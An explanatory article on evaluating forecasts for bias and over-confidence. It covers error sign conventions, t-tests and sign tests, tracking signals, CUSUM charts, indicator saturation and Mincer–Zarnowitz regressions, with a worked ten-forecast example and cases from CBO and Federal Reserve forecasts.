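# Over-prediction and over-confidence in forecasts: how past errors reveal bias and misjudged uncertainty

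## Forecast errors and the four ways a forecast can be off

Forecast evaluation is the comparison of forecasts with what later happened. Meteorologists call it forecast verification, and economists, statisticians and psychologists also do it, using partly different terms. The comparison can expose two separate faults in a series of forecasts. The forecasts may be persistently above or below the outcomes, or the forecaster may misstate how uncertain the forecasts are. A forecaster corrects the first fault by shifting the forecasts up or down, and the second by widening or narrowing the range around them. Past errors are the evidence for both faults, which are easy to confuse.

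Forecasts come in three forms. A point forecast is a single number, such as sales of 100 units next month. *Prediction Intervals* (Chatfield, 1998) gives the usual definition of an interval forecast as a lower and an upper limit between which the forecaster expects the value to lie with a stated probability. A distribution forecast assigns a probability to every range of values that the quantity might take. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) mentions the Bank of England's inflation report as a prominent example.

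A distribution forecast contains the other two forms, since anyone can read a centre and an interval off it. Many forecasters assume a normal distribution, the symmetric bell curve, and give only its centre and standard deviation (the usual measure of spread). The middle 80% of a normal distribution extends 1.28 standard deviations to either side of the centre. A point forecast doesn't state any uncertainty, so past errors can show only whether it was too high or too low. The textbook section *Prediction intervals* calls point forecasts almost worthless without intervals.

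### The error and its sign

Throughout what follows, the forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast:

error = outcome − forecast

A forecast's error is the actual value minus the forecast. If the forecast was 100 and sales came to 90, the error is −10. A negative error means that the forecast was too high, and a run of mostly negative errors points to over-prediction. Chatfield uses this definition and labels each error with the date of the forecast and its horizon (how far ahead the forecast reaches), because errors generally grow with the horizon and a mixture of horizons is hard to interpret.

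Other fields subtract the outcome from the forecast. ECMWF, the European weather-forecasting centre, defines the mean error as forecast minus verifying value in its *Score definitions and requirements*. The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which publishes economic and budget projections for Congress, uses the same order. Its five-year forecasts of the interest rate on three-month Treasury bills had an average error of +1.2 percentage points, meaning they were too high on average (CBO, 2023). Subtracting the forecast from the outcome would give −1.2. The agency's review of its budget projections, CBO (2026), reverses the order for deficits, which it records as negative numbers, so that a minus sign always marks an underestimate.

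Green and Tashman (2008), in *Should We Define Forecast Error as E = F - A Or E = A - F?*, asked members of the International Institute of Forecasters to vote on the question, but the vote did not settle it. Green and Tashman (2009), in *Percentage Error*, reported that respondents had made good arguments for both definitions. The choice makes no substantive difference, but a reader who assumes the wrong sign convention for a published average error will mistake over-prediction for under-prediction.

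Computing an error also requires agreeing on which outcome to compare with the forecast, and that can take more thought than choosing the sign. The budget office projects what will happen if current law and policy continue. Before computing errors, it adjusts its projections for laws that Congress passed later, but not for most changes in administrative policy, such as the tariff increases of 2025. Its adjusted June 2024 projection put customs duties for 2025 at $76 billion, and the government collected $195 billion. Total revenue was $334 billion above the projection. Excluding customs duties, the gap was $216 billion. Both gaps are legitimate forecast errors, the first for total revenue and the second for something closer to what the agency was trying to estimate.

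### Why residuals will not do

Residuals are the differences between the past observations used to fit a statistical model and the values the model gives for them. They are poor evidence about both over-prediction and over-confidence, although they look like forecast errors.

A test for bias, or error in location, will never find any in the residuals of an ordinary regression with an intercept (a constant term). OTexts' *Evaluating the regression model* points out that the fitting procedure forces these residuals to add up to zero. Their average is therefore zero however badly the model will forecast next year.

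Residuals usually understate the spread of forecast errors. The fitting procedure chooses the model's parameters to bring the fitted values close to the data, so every observation has helped determine the curve that then "predicts" it. Trying several models and keeping the one that fits best shrinks the residuals further. The world may also change after the fitting period ends, and the residuals cannot reflect that change.

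The gap between residuals and true forecast errors depends on the model. The textbook section *Evaluating forecast accuracy* forecasts the Dow Jones share index with a very simple method, adding the average past change to the latest value. The typical residual was 22.5 points, and the typical error of true forecasts, made only from earlier data, was 22.7. Chatfield describes a much larger gap for a set of neural networks fitted to a well-known series of airline data. The standard deviation of their one-step-ahead errors was about twice as large on new data as on the training data, and the ratio was larger still for the more complicated networks. If a forecaster built 80% intervals from those training errors, and the errors were normal and centred on zero, the intervals would hold only about 48% of new outcomes.

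*Prediction intervals too narrow* (2014), a post on the forecasting blog Hyndsight, lists four sources of uncertainty in time series forecasts: the random error term, the estimated parameters, the choice of model, and whether the process that generated the past data will continue. Standard intervals generally account for only the random error. The post reports that, for one family of models, nominal 95% intervals could contain as few as 71% to 87% of outcomes in data not used to fit the models.

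The choice of model can be the largest source of uncertainty that a forecast leaves out. Chatfield describes David Draper's study of ten econometric models for the price of oil, all using data up to 1980. Their forecasts for 1990 often differed widely, and none of the ten intervals contained the actual price. Draper attributed only about 20% of the total predictive variance (the squared standard deviation) to uncertainty about the future given the chosen model, which is the only part analysts normally count.

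So the checks need errors from forecasts made without using the outcome. These can come from an archive of published forecasts or from a test set, a stretch of data that the analyst keeps from the model until fitting is over.

### Two pairs of faults

The two faults of location are over-prediction and under-prediction, in which forecasts are too high or too low on average. Both describe a series of forecasts, since any single forecast can miss by bad luck. The Australian weather-research centre CAWCR, following the meteorologist Allan Murphy, describes bias as the correspondence between the mean forecast and the mean observation. The budget office calls the absence of bias "centeredness".

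A forecast's spread is wrong if the forecast is over-confident, with stated intervals too narrow for the errors that occur, or if it has excess uncertainty, with intervals that are too wide. Excess uncertainty gets less attention but is fairly common in statistical work. According to the tutorial *Evaluating a prediction interval*, models that fit poorly tend to produce intervals that are too wide, while more complex methods tend to produce intervals that are too narrow. OTexts describes a case in which only the spread is wrong. If a regression's successive errors are correlated, its forecasts are still unbiased, but their intervals will usually be wider than necessary.

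A forecaster can have a fault from one pair (over- or under-prediction), from the other (over- or under-confidence), from both or from neither. Each of the four faults produces a differently shaped curve on a probability plot, but they are hard to tell apart in a simple count of hits and misses, as a small calculation shows.

Suppose monthly sales follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and nobody can predict them any better than that. Anna forecasts 110 every month and states a standard deviation of 10. Her spread is right, but her forecasts are too high. Her 80% interval runs from 97.2 to 122.8. Because sales center on 100, 39% of outcomes fall below her interval, about 1% fall above it, and only 60% fall inside.

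Ben correctly centres his forecast on 100 but states a standard deviation of only 6.6. His 80% interval runs from 91.6 to 108.4 and, like Anna's, contains 60% of the outcomes. Only Ben is over-confident, but a count of hits alone would not distinguish him from Anna. Her spread is correct, and if she lowered her forecasts by 10, her intervals would contain 80% of outcomes without being any wider. Gneiting and colleagues include Anna's case, a forecast shifted by one standard deviation with the correct spread, among their examples, and it fails all three definitions of calibration they set out.

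The confusion also runs the other way, because wide intervals can hide a bias. Anna might notice her misses and decide to base her intervals on the size of her past errors. A common measure of size is the root mean square error: square the errors, average the squares, take the square root. It mixes the two faults, because

mean squared error = (average error)² + variance of the errors

Anna's average error is −10 and the variance of her errors is 100, so her mean squared error is 200, and the square root of that is 14.1. If she stated 14.1 as her standard deviation, her 80% intervals would contain 79% of outcomes, which is almost exactly the right share, even though her forecasts would still be 10 units too high on average.

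Chatfield notes that the standard formula for a prediction interval, centred on the point forecast, assumes an unbiased forecast. The mean squared error equals the variance only in that case. The budget office normally uses the root mean square error of its past forecasts as a range with about a two-thirds chance of containing the outcome. Where the bias is large relative to that figure, it instead uses the "two-thirds spread", the range of past errors after it discards the highest sixth and the lowest sixth. For the five-year Treasury bill forecasts, the root mean square error was 1.6 points, which gives a band 3.2 points wide, while the middle two-thirds of the errors spanned only 2.5 points. The rule stops a bias from inflating the stated uncertainty but does not remove the bias.

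### Other meanings of over-confidence, and three more terms

Psychologists use "overconfidence" for more than narrow intervals. Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), found three meanings in the research literature and illustrated them with quizzes:

- *Overestimation* is thinking that one did better than one did. A student believes that she answered five of ten questions correctly and in fact answered three.
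- *Overplacement* is ranking oneself too high among others. A student guesses that her score was the best in the class when half the class beat her.
- *Overprecision* is excessive certainty that one's beliefs are accurate. People give 90% intervals for the length of the Nile and similar quantities, and the intervals contain the truth less than half the time.

Overestimation is a fault of location. The student forecast 5 and the outcome was 3, so the error is −2. Detecting overplacement requires other people's scores as well as the student's own forecasts and results. Only overprecision is a fault of spread, and from here on "over-confidence" refers only to overprecision. Soll, Palley and colleagues, in *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, describe it as concentrating too much probability around a favoured answer, relative to one's accuracy.

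The distinction matters in practice because the three do not rise and fall together. On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their own scores yet believe they did worse than others. On easy tasks, they tend to underestimate their scores yet believe they did better than others. Moore and Healy also found that the most common experimental design cannot separate overestimation from overprecision. Experimenters ask, for instance, whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and then how likely the participant is to have answered correctly. A participant who is too sure overrates both her performance and the precision of her knowledge, so, as with Anna and Ben, one number reflects two faults. About 74% of the studies of overestimation used this design.

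*Calibration* is agreement between forecasts and what then happens; for example, about 80% of outcomes should fall inside 80% intervals. *Sharpness* is how concentrated the forecast distributions are, regardless of the outcomes. Gneiting and colleagues recommend that forecasters seek the sharpest forecasts that are still calibrated, because calibration alone is not enough. In their simulation, one weather forecaster uses the current state of the atmosphere and another quotes the long-run climate every day. Both have 80% intervals that contain 80% of outcomes, but the first forecaster's intervals are about 30% narrower.

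*Conditional bias* is bias that depends on circumstances, as when high forecasts are too high while low ones are about right. It can cancel out in an overall average. Gneiting and colleagues borrow an example from Thomas Hamill, in which a master forecaster assigns each task at random to one of three students. One student's forecasts are half a standard deviation too high, another's are half a standard deviation too low, and the third's are centred correctly but have a stated standard deviation 30% too large. Over a long series the average error is near zero, although none of the three forecasts well.

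### The ten-forecast example

The following made-up data set is small enough to work through by hand. A forecaster issues ten forecasts, listed in date order, and states a standard deviation of 2 for each. Assuming normally distributed errors, each 80% interval is the forecast plus or minus 1.28 × 2 = 2.56.

| No. | Forecast | Outcome | Error (outcome − forecast) | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
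| 1 | 10 | 11 | +1 | 7.44 to 12.56 |
| 2 | 12 | 11 | −1 | 9.44 to 14.56 |
| 3 | 14 | 16 | +2 | 11.44 to 16.56 |
| 4 | 16 | 13 | −3 | 13.44 to 18.56 |
| 5 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 15.44 to 20.56 |
| 6 | 20 | 16 | −4 | 17.44 to 22.56 |
| 7 | 22 | 23 | +1 | 19.44 to 24.56 |
| 8 | 24 | 19 | −5 | 21.44 to 26.56 |
| 9 | 26 | 24 | −2 | 23.44 to 28.56 |
| 10 | 28 | 24 | −4 | 25.44 to 30.56 |

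## Testing the average error and watching it over time

The ten errors in the example add up to −15, so the mean error is −1.5, which means the forecasts were 1.5 units too high on average. A forecaster with no bias could also get a mean error that far from zero by luck, so an analyst has to work out how often that would happen.

### The mean error and its t-test

The usual tool is the t-test, which compares the mean error with its own margin of uncertainty. In the example it takes four steps:

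1. Divide the total by the number of errors. The mean is −15 / 10 = −1.5.
2. Find the standard deviation of the errors around that mean. The squared distances from −1.5 add up to 54.5. Dividing by 9, one less than the number of errors, and taking the square root gives 2.46.
3. Divide 2.46 by the square root of 10. The result, 0.78, is the standard error, which measures how far the average of ten such errors typically strays from the long-run average.
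4. Divide the mean by its standard error. The t-statistic is −1.5 / 0.78 = −1.93.

If the true bias is zero and the errors are independent and normal, the t-statistic for ten errors (nine degrees of freedom) lies outside ±2.26 in only 5% of samples. The example's t-statistic is inside that range. An unbiased forecaster would get a result at least this extreme about 9% of the time, so the mean error is not significant at the conventional 5% level.

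That is a long way from showing that the forecasts are unbiased. The 95% confidence interval for the true mean error runs from −3.3 to +0.3, so the data are compatible with no bias and also with a bias twice the size of the one observed. Economists usually write the same test as a regression of the errors on a constant, which Jacob Mincer and Victor Zarnowitz proposed in 1969. (A fuller version of their regression also includes the forecast itself.)

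Small biases are hard to detect because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts. Halving the bias roughly quadruples the number needed. These are the numbers that give a t-test an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, for independent normal errors:

| True bias, as a share of the errors' standard deviation | Forecasts needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
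| 1/2 | 34 |
| 1/4 | 128 |
| 1/10 | 787 |

If the true bias in the ten-forecast example were −1.5 and the errors had a standard deviation of 2.46, a test of the average error would detect the bias only about 40% of the time. The forecaster would need about 24 forecasts for an 80% chance of detecting it. An agency that publishes one forecast a year, with a bias of a quarter of a standard deviation, would need more than a century of forecasts to have the same chance.

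### The median error and the sign test

The median error is the middle value when the errors are sorted from lowest to highest. With ten errors, the median is halfway between the fifth and sixth. Here those are −2 and −1, so the median is −1.5, the same as the mean.

The matching test for a median forecast is the sign test, which counts positive and negative errors and ignores their size. If a forecast is the median of what might happen, the outcome is equally likely to land above or below it, so the signs should behave like tosses of a fair coin. The example has six negative errors, three positive ones and a zero, which the test drops. Nine tosses of a fair coin split 6–3 or more unevenly 51% of the time, so the test gives no evidence of bias here. When errors are normal, the sign test needs about 57% more forecasts than the t-test to detect the same small bias in a large sample. Its advantage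 is that an enormous error counts no more than a tiny one.

The t-test on the average error suits forecasts of the mean, while the sign test suits forecasts of the median. The mean and median are equal in a symmetric distribution, but many quantities are skewed. Suppose a repair is equally likely to cost 80, 90, 100, 110 or 220, so the median is 100 and the mean is 120. If a forecaster always states the mean, the average error is zero, but four errors in five are negative, and a sign test will soon indicate over-prediction. If a forecaster always states the median, positive and negative errors are equally common, but the average error is +20, and the t-test will eventually indicate under-prediction. Each test indicates a bias even though the forecaster correctly stated the intended quantity.

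The two tests can also disagree on real forecasts. *Evaluating Government Budget Forecasts*, by Ericsson and Martinez, lists 35 years of US federal debt forecasts, for 1984 to 2018, from the CBO's annual analysis of the president's budget. The mean error was −0.32% of the debt, with a t-statistic of −1.38, which is not significant. Yet the forecast was too high in 24 of the 35 years, and a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven only about 4% of the time. The median error was about −0.5%. A few large under-predictions, the largest nearly 4% in 2008, pulled the mean towards zero.

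### Forecasts that overlap

Both tests assume that the errors are independent. Forecasts made more than one step ahead break this assumption even when the forecaster does nothing wrong.

Suppose a forecaster predicts sales three months ahead, every month, and each month brings a surprise that shifts sales permanently. The January forecast, for April, misses because of the surprises in February, March and April. The February forecast, for May, misses because of those in March, April and May. Both errors include the March and April surprises, so they tend to have the same sign. The errors of the January and March forecasts share only April's surprise, and those of the January and April forecasts share none. In general, the errors of forecasts made h steps ahead are correlated with errors up to h−1 periods away (lag h−1). Correlation at longer lags suggests that the forecaster ignored information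 available when making the forecast.

Shared surprises mean that a long run of errors on one side of zero is weaker evidence of bias than it looks. If the monthly surprises are all of similar size, the errors in this example have correlations of 2/3 at lag 1 and 1/3 at lag 2. The variance of their mean is then about three times what the ordinary formula gives:

1 + 2 × (2/3 + 1/3) = 3

The correct standard error is therefore about 1.7 times the ordinary one, so thirty-six overlapping forecasts contain about as much information about bias as twelve independent ones.

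Robust standard errors allow for this by estimating the correlations from the errors themselves. The ordinary formula divides the variance of the errors by their number. The robust formula first adds to that variance twice the covariance between errors one period apart, twice the covariance between errors two periods apart, and so on up to a chosen lag. The widely used Newey–West version gives longer lags less weight, which guarantees a positive variance but makes the correction too small. With two lags in the sales example, it multiplies the variance by about 2.1 when the right factor is 3. Analysts therefore often include more than h−1 lags. In short series the estimated correlations are unreliable, and a cruder remedy is to test only every h-th forecast.

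Ericsson, Fiallos and Seymour, in *Detecting Time-dependent Bias in the Fed's Greenbook Forecasts of Foreign GDP Growth*, used robust standard errors to test for bias in forecasts that US Federal Reserve staff made between 1998 and 2008. The Greenbook is the staff's briefing for the officials who set interest rates. China's annualised growth exceeded the four-quarter-ahead forecast by 1.82 percentage points on average, with a standard error of 0.47. This average error is almost four standard errors from zero, which is clear evidence of under-prediction. Mexico's growth fell short of the forecast by 1.36 points on average, but the standard error was 0.75, so the shortfall was not significant at the 5% level.

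### The tracking signal

A t-test checks for bias in a finished series of errors. A company that forecasts demand for thousands of products wants to detect a new bias soon after it appears, so that it doesn't run out of stock when demand rises or overstock when demand falls. Repeating the t-test after every forecast is a poor solution because each test adds another chance of a false alarm. If an analyst tests the accumulated errors at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches, an unbiased forecaster will fail at least once about 19% of the time.

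Inventory managers often use a tracking signal instead:

tracking signal = cumulative error / mean absolute error

The mean absolute error is the average size of the errors, ignoring their signs. Dividing by it expresses the cumulative error in units of a typical miss. After each new outcome, the analyst adds the latest error to the running total, updates the mean absolute error and divides. In the ten-forecast example:

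| No. | Error | Cumulative error | Mean absolute error so far | Tracking signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 | 1.00 | +1.0 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.0 |
| 3 | +2 | +2 | 1.33 | +1.5 |
| 4 | −3 | −1 | 1.75 | −0.6 |
| 5 | 0 | −1 | 1.40 | −0.7 |
| 6 | −4 | −5 | 1.83 | −2.7 |
| 7 | +1 | −4 | 1.71 | −2.3 |
| 8 | −5 | −9 | 2.13 | −4.2 |
| 9 | −2 | −11 | 2.11 | −5.2 |
| 10 | −4 | −15 | 2.30 | −6.5 |

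The textbook chapter *Forecast Accuracy* (Hawkes Learning) gives the usual rule that a signal above +4 or below −4 means the forecast is biased, and a sustained trend in the signal is a warning. In the example, the signal falls below −4 at the eighth forecast and ends at −15 / 2.3 = −6.5. By this rule the example clearly over-predicts, although the t-test on the same ten errors was inconclusive.

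The rule produces too many false alarms of bias. For normal errors, one standard deviation is about 1.25 mean absolute errors. The sum of ten independent errors has a standard deviation √10, or about 3.16, times that of a single error, or about 4 mean absolute errors. After ten forecasts, the customary limit is therefore only about one standard deviation from zero, and an unbiased forecaster's cumulative error will be outside it roughly 31% of the time. After 100 forecasts, the cumulative error has a standard deviation of 12.5 mean absolute errors and will be outside the limit about 75% of the time.

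A limit near 4 would make sense for a single error, since three standard deviations equal about 3.75 mean absolute errors, but the spread of a sum of errors grows as more errors are added. The example's −6.5 is about 1.6 standard deviations from zero, close to the t-test's result. The signal is the t-statistic in different units, so at any given date it adds no evidence beyond the t-test.

Fixed limits on the cumulative error can work when the forecasting method corrects for its own errors. *CUSUM vs Smoothed-Error Forecast Monitoring Schemes* (Gardner, 1985) simulated exponential smoothing, which moves each new forecast a fixed fraction of the way towards the latest outcome. Each test used 1,000 artificial series. Depending on the settings, limits between 4.0 and 6.3 gave one false alarm per 100 periods on average. Under this method, the cumulative error is proportional to how far the forecast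 has moved since the start. It stays within bounds while the series keeps a constant level, because the forecast stays near that level. Expert forecasts do not follow this rule, so these limits do not apply to an archive of them.

Gardner also measured how long the signal took to detect a sudden jump in the series. In one setting, it took an average of 18 periods to detect a jump of half a standard deviation, 8 periods for one standard deviation and 3 periods for three.

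A rival signal, named after D. W. Trigg, replaces the cumulative error with a weighted average that gives older errors less weight, and divides it by a similar average of the errors' absolute sizes. The result always lies between −1 and +1. Baylor University's *Monitoring and Revising Forecasts* sets the limit at 0.5 if the latest error gets a weight of 0.1, and at 0.74 if the weight is 0.2. In the least favourable of Gardner's settings, Trigg's signal took 41 periods to detect a jump of one standard deviation, while the cumulative error signal took 8. *Dominant tracking signals* (1988) judged the two by new criteria and ranked Trigg's higher. It also found that the available limits can give false-alarm rates substantially different from those stated. A company adopting either signal would do well to simulate its own forecasting method and set the limit from the results.

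### The CUSUM chart

CUSUM is short for cumulative sum. *The Use of Cumulative Sum (Cusum) Techniques* discusses bringing the method from industrial process control to sales forecasting, where it can show that demand has changed or that a forecasting system no longer works.

An analyst plots the cumulative error against time. The slope over any stretch equals the average error in that stretch. A level line means no bias, a steady fall means over-prediction, and a bend shows roughly when a bias began.

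In the ten-forecast example, the line falls from 0 to −1 over the first five forecasts, a slope of −0.2 per forecast, and from −1 to −15 over the last five, a slope of −2.8. Something seems to have gone wrong around the sixth forecast, but the evidence is thin because the difference between the halves has a t-statistic of only 1.9. The cause is also unclear from the chart, because the forecasts rise from 10 to 28 over the series and the bias could come from later dates or from higher forecasts.

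Since the sum of unbiased errors wanders, a formal CUSUM test subtracts a small allowance at every step. To watch for over-prediction:

1. Start a running score at zero.
2. After each outcome, add the amount by which the forecast was too high, or subtract the amount by which it was too low.
3. Subtract the allowance, commonly half a standard deviation. If the score is now negative, reset it to zero.
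4. Raise an alarm when the score passes a limit, commonly four or five standard deviations.

A second score, with the signs reversed, detects under-prediction. The allowance pulls both scores back towards zero, so the limit can stay fixed. With a limit of four standard deviations and independent normal errors, the two scores together give a false alarm about once every 170 forecasts on average, and detect a bias of one standard deviation after about eight forecasts.

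The forecaster in the example stated a standard deviation of 2, which makes the allowance 1 and the limit 8. The over-prediction score runs 0, 0, 0, 2, 1, 4, 2, 6, 7, 10 and raises an alarm at the tenth forecast. But the actual standard deviation of the errors was 2.46. With that figure, the limit is 9.8 and the score reaches only 8.4, so there is no alarm. A forecaster who understates the uncertainty will therefore set off bias alarms too easily.

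Katz (2020), in *Monitoring Forecast Models Using Control Charts*, uses related charts to decide whether to keep, refit or replace a forecasting model.

### Biases that cancel

A mean error near zero can hide large biases of opposite sign. In *Time-dependent Bias in the Fed's Greenbook Forecasts*, Ericsson, Hood and colleagues give an extreme case, a bias of +10% in the first half of a series and −10% in the second. The t-test has no power to detect this bias because the two halves cancel in the mean, and the change in bias also increases the spread of the errors and therefore the standard error. Anyone who plotted the errors would see the bias immediately.

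The Federal Reserve staff's forecasts of US growth are a milder case. Over 168 quarters, from 1966 to 2007, the mean error one quarter ahead was 0.02 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.20, which gives no evidence of bias on average. But Ericsson and colleagues found biases that depended on the state of the economy. After 1980, growth exceeded the forecasts by about 0.5 points in expansions and fell short of them by about 1.5 points in recessions, while growth over the whole period averaged about 2.8%. They estimate that removing all the biases they found, including some at isolated dates, would have reduced the root mean square error by about 20%.

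The staff might not have been able to achieve that reduction, because economists date recessions afterwards, partly from the low growth itself. A forecaster who sees a one-in-five chance of recession, and correctly forecasts the probability-weighted average of growth with and without one, will be too high whenever the recession comes and slightly too low whenever it doesn't. The paper acknowledges this possibility and adds that the staff may have considered errors in one direction worse, in which case some of the bias was deliberate.

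### Searching for biased dates

Comparing recessions with expansions requires knowing in advance which periods to compare. Impulse indicator saturation uses dummy variables to search for biased dates without specifying them beforehand. A dummy for 2008, for instance, equals 1 in 2008 and 0 in every other year. When it is added to a regression of the errors on a constant, the constant equals the average error in the other years, and the dummy's coefficient equals the 2008 error minus that average.

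A regression can't include a dummy for every year at once, because it would fit perfectly and leave no variation to judge significance against. Ericsson, in *Testing for and Estimating Arbitrarily Time-varying Forecast Bias*, describes a simple version of the search that adds them in two blocks:

1. Include a dummy for every date in the first half of the series. This amounts to comparing each early error with the average of the later ones. Keep the significant dummies.
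2. Do the same for the second half.
3. Put the dummies from both searches into one regression and keep those that are still significant.

In practice the software tries many different blocks. The two-block version keeps nothing on the ten-forecast example, even at the 5% level, because five errors are too few to establish what a normal error looks like.

Ericsson applied the method to three sets of US federal debt forecasts for 1984 to 2012, each made less than nine months before the end of the fiscal year. One came from the CBO's regular outlook, one from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), and one from the CBO's analysis of the president's budget. The search used a 1% significance level. Errors are percentages of the debt, with standard errors in brackets:

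| Forecast | Mean error, all 29 years | Years the search kept | Mean error, other years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBO outlook | +0.27 (0.33) | 1990, 2001–2003, 2008–2010 | −0.58 (0.15) |
| OMB | −0.79 (0.40) | 1990, 2001, 2008, 2009, 2011 | −0.79 (0.18) |
| CBO analysis of the president's budget | −0.36 (0.27) | 1990, 2001, 2008, 2009 | −0.60 (0.16) |

None of the mean errors over all 29 years is significant at the 5% level, but the search found large misses in both directions. The CBO outlook was about 5.6% too low in 2008, and the OMB forecast was about 8% too high in 2009. Debt grew by 8.5% in an average year, so these are serious errors for forecasts made so late in the year. In the remaining years, all three forecasts were slightly but significantly too high.

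Most of the dates lie at or near the start or end of a recession. Ericsson (2017) concluded in *How Biased Are U.S. Government Forecasts of the Federal Debt?* that the biases did not appear to be politically related. In *Improving empirical models and forecasts with saturation-based machine learning*, Martinez and Ericsson (2025) extended the approach to forecasts of the US labour market.

### Are the breaks real?

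Ericsson argues that even a search over as many dummies as there are observations finds few breaks by chance, and that the expected number is known. If the errors contain no breaks, the share of dummies that survive is roughly equal to the significance level, so a search over 100 dummies at the 1% level keeps one on average. For 29 years of debt forecasts, the expected number is 0.3, and the searches kept between four and seven. The Federal Reserve study used a stricter level of 0.3% on its 168 quarters, which implies about half a false find per search. It kept dummies for three to five quarters for each variable, in addition to the general effect of recessions or inflationary pressure.

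This reply answers the objection about pure chance, but the calculation assumes that the spread of the errors is constant and that very large errors are no more common than in a normal distribution. The debt forecasts do not fit these assumptions. Ericsson and Martinez report that the root mean square error of the CBO outlook rose from 0.99% in 1984–2000 to 2.13% in 2001–2018. A search that uses the earlier period as its standard may find bias in the later forecasts when those years were only harder to predict.

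In *Comment on "How Biased are US Government Forecasts of the Federal Debt?"*, Gamber and Liebner (2017) interpreted the debt results differently and described the method as a general way to detect faulty models. In *Interpreting estimates of forecast bias*, Ericsson (2017) conceded that changing variance could explain the findings, but maintained that the combined evidence favours biases that vary over time.

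Correlated errors can also mislead these tests. In *Indicator saturation to detect structural breaks in time series*, Pretis responds to a blog post in which the method produced spurious breaks, and attributes them to a model with only a constant, which ignored features such as seasonality. The basic test of forecast bias also contains only a constant, so it needs the same care when multi-step forecasts overlap, because their errors are correlated.

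With one forecast a year, we cannot tell a one-year bias from a single very unlucky miss using the numbers alone. The argument for bias is that the flagged dates match turning points in the economy. The agreement between the three sets of forecasts is weaker evidence than it seems, because all three predicted the same outcome from much the same information. The list of dates also changes as data are added. When Ericsson and Martinez extended the data to 2018, the number of flagged years for the CBO outlook fell from seven to one, 2008.

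Extending the data did not remove the small over-prediction in ordinary years in the CBO's analysis of the president's budget. Outside the three years that the search then flagged, the mean error was −0.44%, with a standard error of 0.17. This fits the earlier count, in which 24 of 35 forecasts were too high. Correct forecasts of a mean would also produce this pattern if debt usually comes in a little below expectations and occasionally, in a crisis, far above them.

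## Plotting outcomes against forecasts

A plot of outcomes against forecasts shows whether errors depend on the size of the forecast, which an average error cannot show. In the ten-forecast example, nearly all the over-prediction came from the five highest forecasts. A line fitted through the points measures this pattern.

### Reading the plot

Each forecast becomes one point, with the forecast on the horizontal axis and the outcome on the vertical axis, both on the same scale. A 45-degree diagonal marks where the two are equal. Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, call it the line of perfect forecasts and credit the diagram to the economist Henri Theil. The vertical distance from the diagonal to a point is the forecast error, so points below the diagonal are over-predictions.

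If the forecasts are too high by the same amount at every level, the points scatter around a line parallel to the diagonal and below it. The forecaster can correct this by subtracting that amount from each forecast.

The correction is different when the points rise less steeply than the diagonal and cross it. High forecasts are then too high and low ones too low. The forecaster has exaggerated the differences between occasions, and should move each forecast part of the way towards the crossing point. If the points rise more steeply than the diagonal, the forecasts do not go high or low enough. The mean error can be zero in both cases.

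The points may also follow a curve. Suppose forecasts of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 precede outcomes of 8, 21, 32, 41 and 48. The errors (outcome minus forecast) are −2, +1, +2, +1 and −2, so the forecasts are too high at both ends and too low in the middle. Neither a t-test on the mean error nor a straight-line regression would detect this pattern, because the mean error is zero and the best-fitting straight line is exactly the diagonal.

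If the points fan out as the forecasts rise but stay centred on the diagonal, the forecasts are unbiased, but their uncertainty grows with the size of the forecast. A forecaster who states the same standard deviation every time will then be over-confident in high forecasts, under-confident in low ones, or both.

Sometimes one or two points far from the rest create the whole pattern. Covering them with a thumb is a quick way to check whether the other points still show it. Mincer and Zarnowitz warn that curves and fans are hard to establish in small samples, so they concentrate on a straight line.

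### The Mincer–Zarnowitz regression

The regression fits this line to the plot:

outcome = a + b × forecast + remainder

Least squares chooses the a and b that make the sum of the squared vertical distances from the line as small as possible:

b = covariance of forecasts and outcomes / variance of forecasts

a = mean outcome − b × mean forecast

In the ten-forecast example, the mean forecast is 19 and the mean outcome is 17.5. Multiplying each forecast's deviation from its mean by the matching outcome's deviation from its mean, then adding the ten products, gives 251. The squared deviations of the forecasts add up to 330. The slope b is therefore 251 / 330 = 0.7606, and a = 17.5 − 0.7606 × 19 = 3.05.

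The intercept is the height of the line at a forecast of zero, far outside the data, so its positive value does not mean that the forecasts were too low. The line crosses the diagonal at a forecast of about 12.7 and lies below it for higher forecasts. At a forecast of 28, the predicted outcome is 24.3.

Subtracting the forecast from both sides of the regression shows what the two coefficients should be:

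error = a + (b − 1) × forecast + remainder

If a = 0 and b = 1, the error has no linear relationship with the forecast. If b differs from 1, the error is correlated with the forecast, and the forecaster could have reduced the squared errors by issuing a + b × forecast instead. Mincer and Zarnowitz call forecasts with a slope of 1 "efficient". They also use the regression to split the mean squared error into parts.

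### The joint test

Estimates from a sample will never be exactly 0 and 1, so the analyst has to ask whether they are further away than chance would explain. The F-test examines both conditions together:

1. Add up the squared distances from the diagonal. These are the squared forecast errors, and in the example they total 77.
2. Add up the squared distances from the fitted line. They total 35.6.
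3. Divide the improvement, 41.4, by the two coefficients that were free to move. The result is 20.7.
4. Divide 35.6 by 8, the number of points minus two, to get the variance around the fitted line, 4.45.
5. Divide 20.7 by 4.45. The F-statistic is 4.65.

If a = 0 and b = 1, and the errors are independent and normal with constant spread, F would exceed 4.46 in only 5% of samples. The example's F is just over that limit, with a p-value of 4.6%, so this test rejects the forecasts at the 5% level, although the t-test on the same errors did not.

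The two tests differ for a simple reason. F is the average of two squared t-statistics, one for the mean error and one for the tilt. Removing the tilt reduces the standard deviation of the scatter from 2.46 to 2.11, so the t-statistic for the mean error grows from −1.93 to −2.25. The t-statistic for the tilt is −2.06. Neither passes its own limit of ±2.31, but together they are enough:

(2.25² + 2.06²) / 2 = 4.65

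This evidence is fragile. The 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from 0.49 to 1.03, which includes 1. Leaving out any single forecast except the third or the seventh brings the F-statistic below its limit. Points at the ends of the range affect the slope most. Raising the outcome at a forecast of 28 by one unit raises the slope by 0.027, nine times as much as the same change at a forecast of 20.

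The regression also cannot show whether the bias comes from higher forecasts or later dates, because the tilt in this plot and the bend in the CUSUM chart reflect the same evidence. To separate the two explanations, an analyst would need some low forecasts late in the series or some high ones early on.

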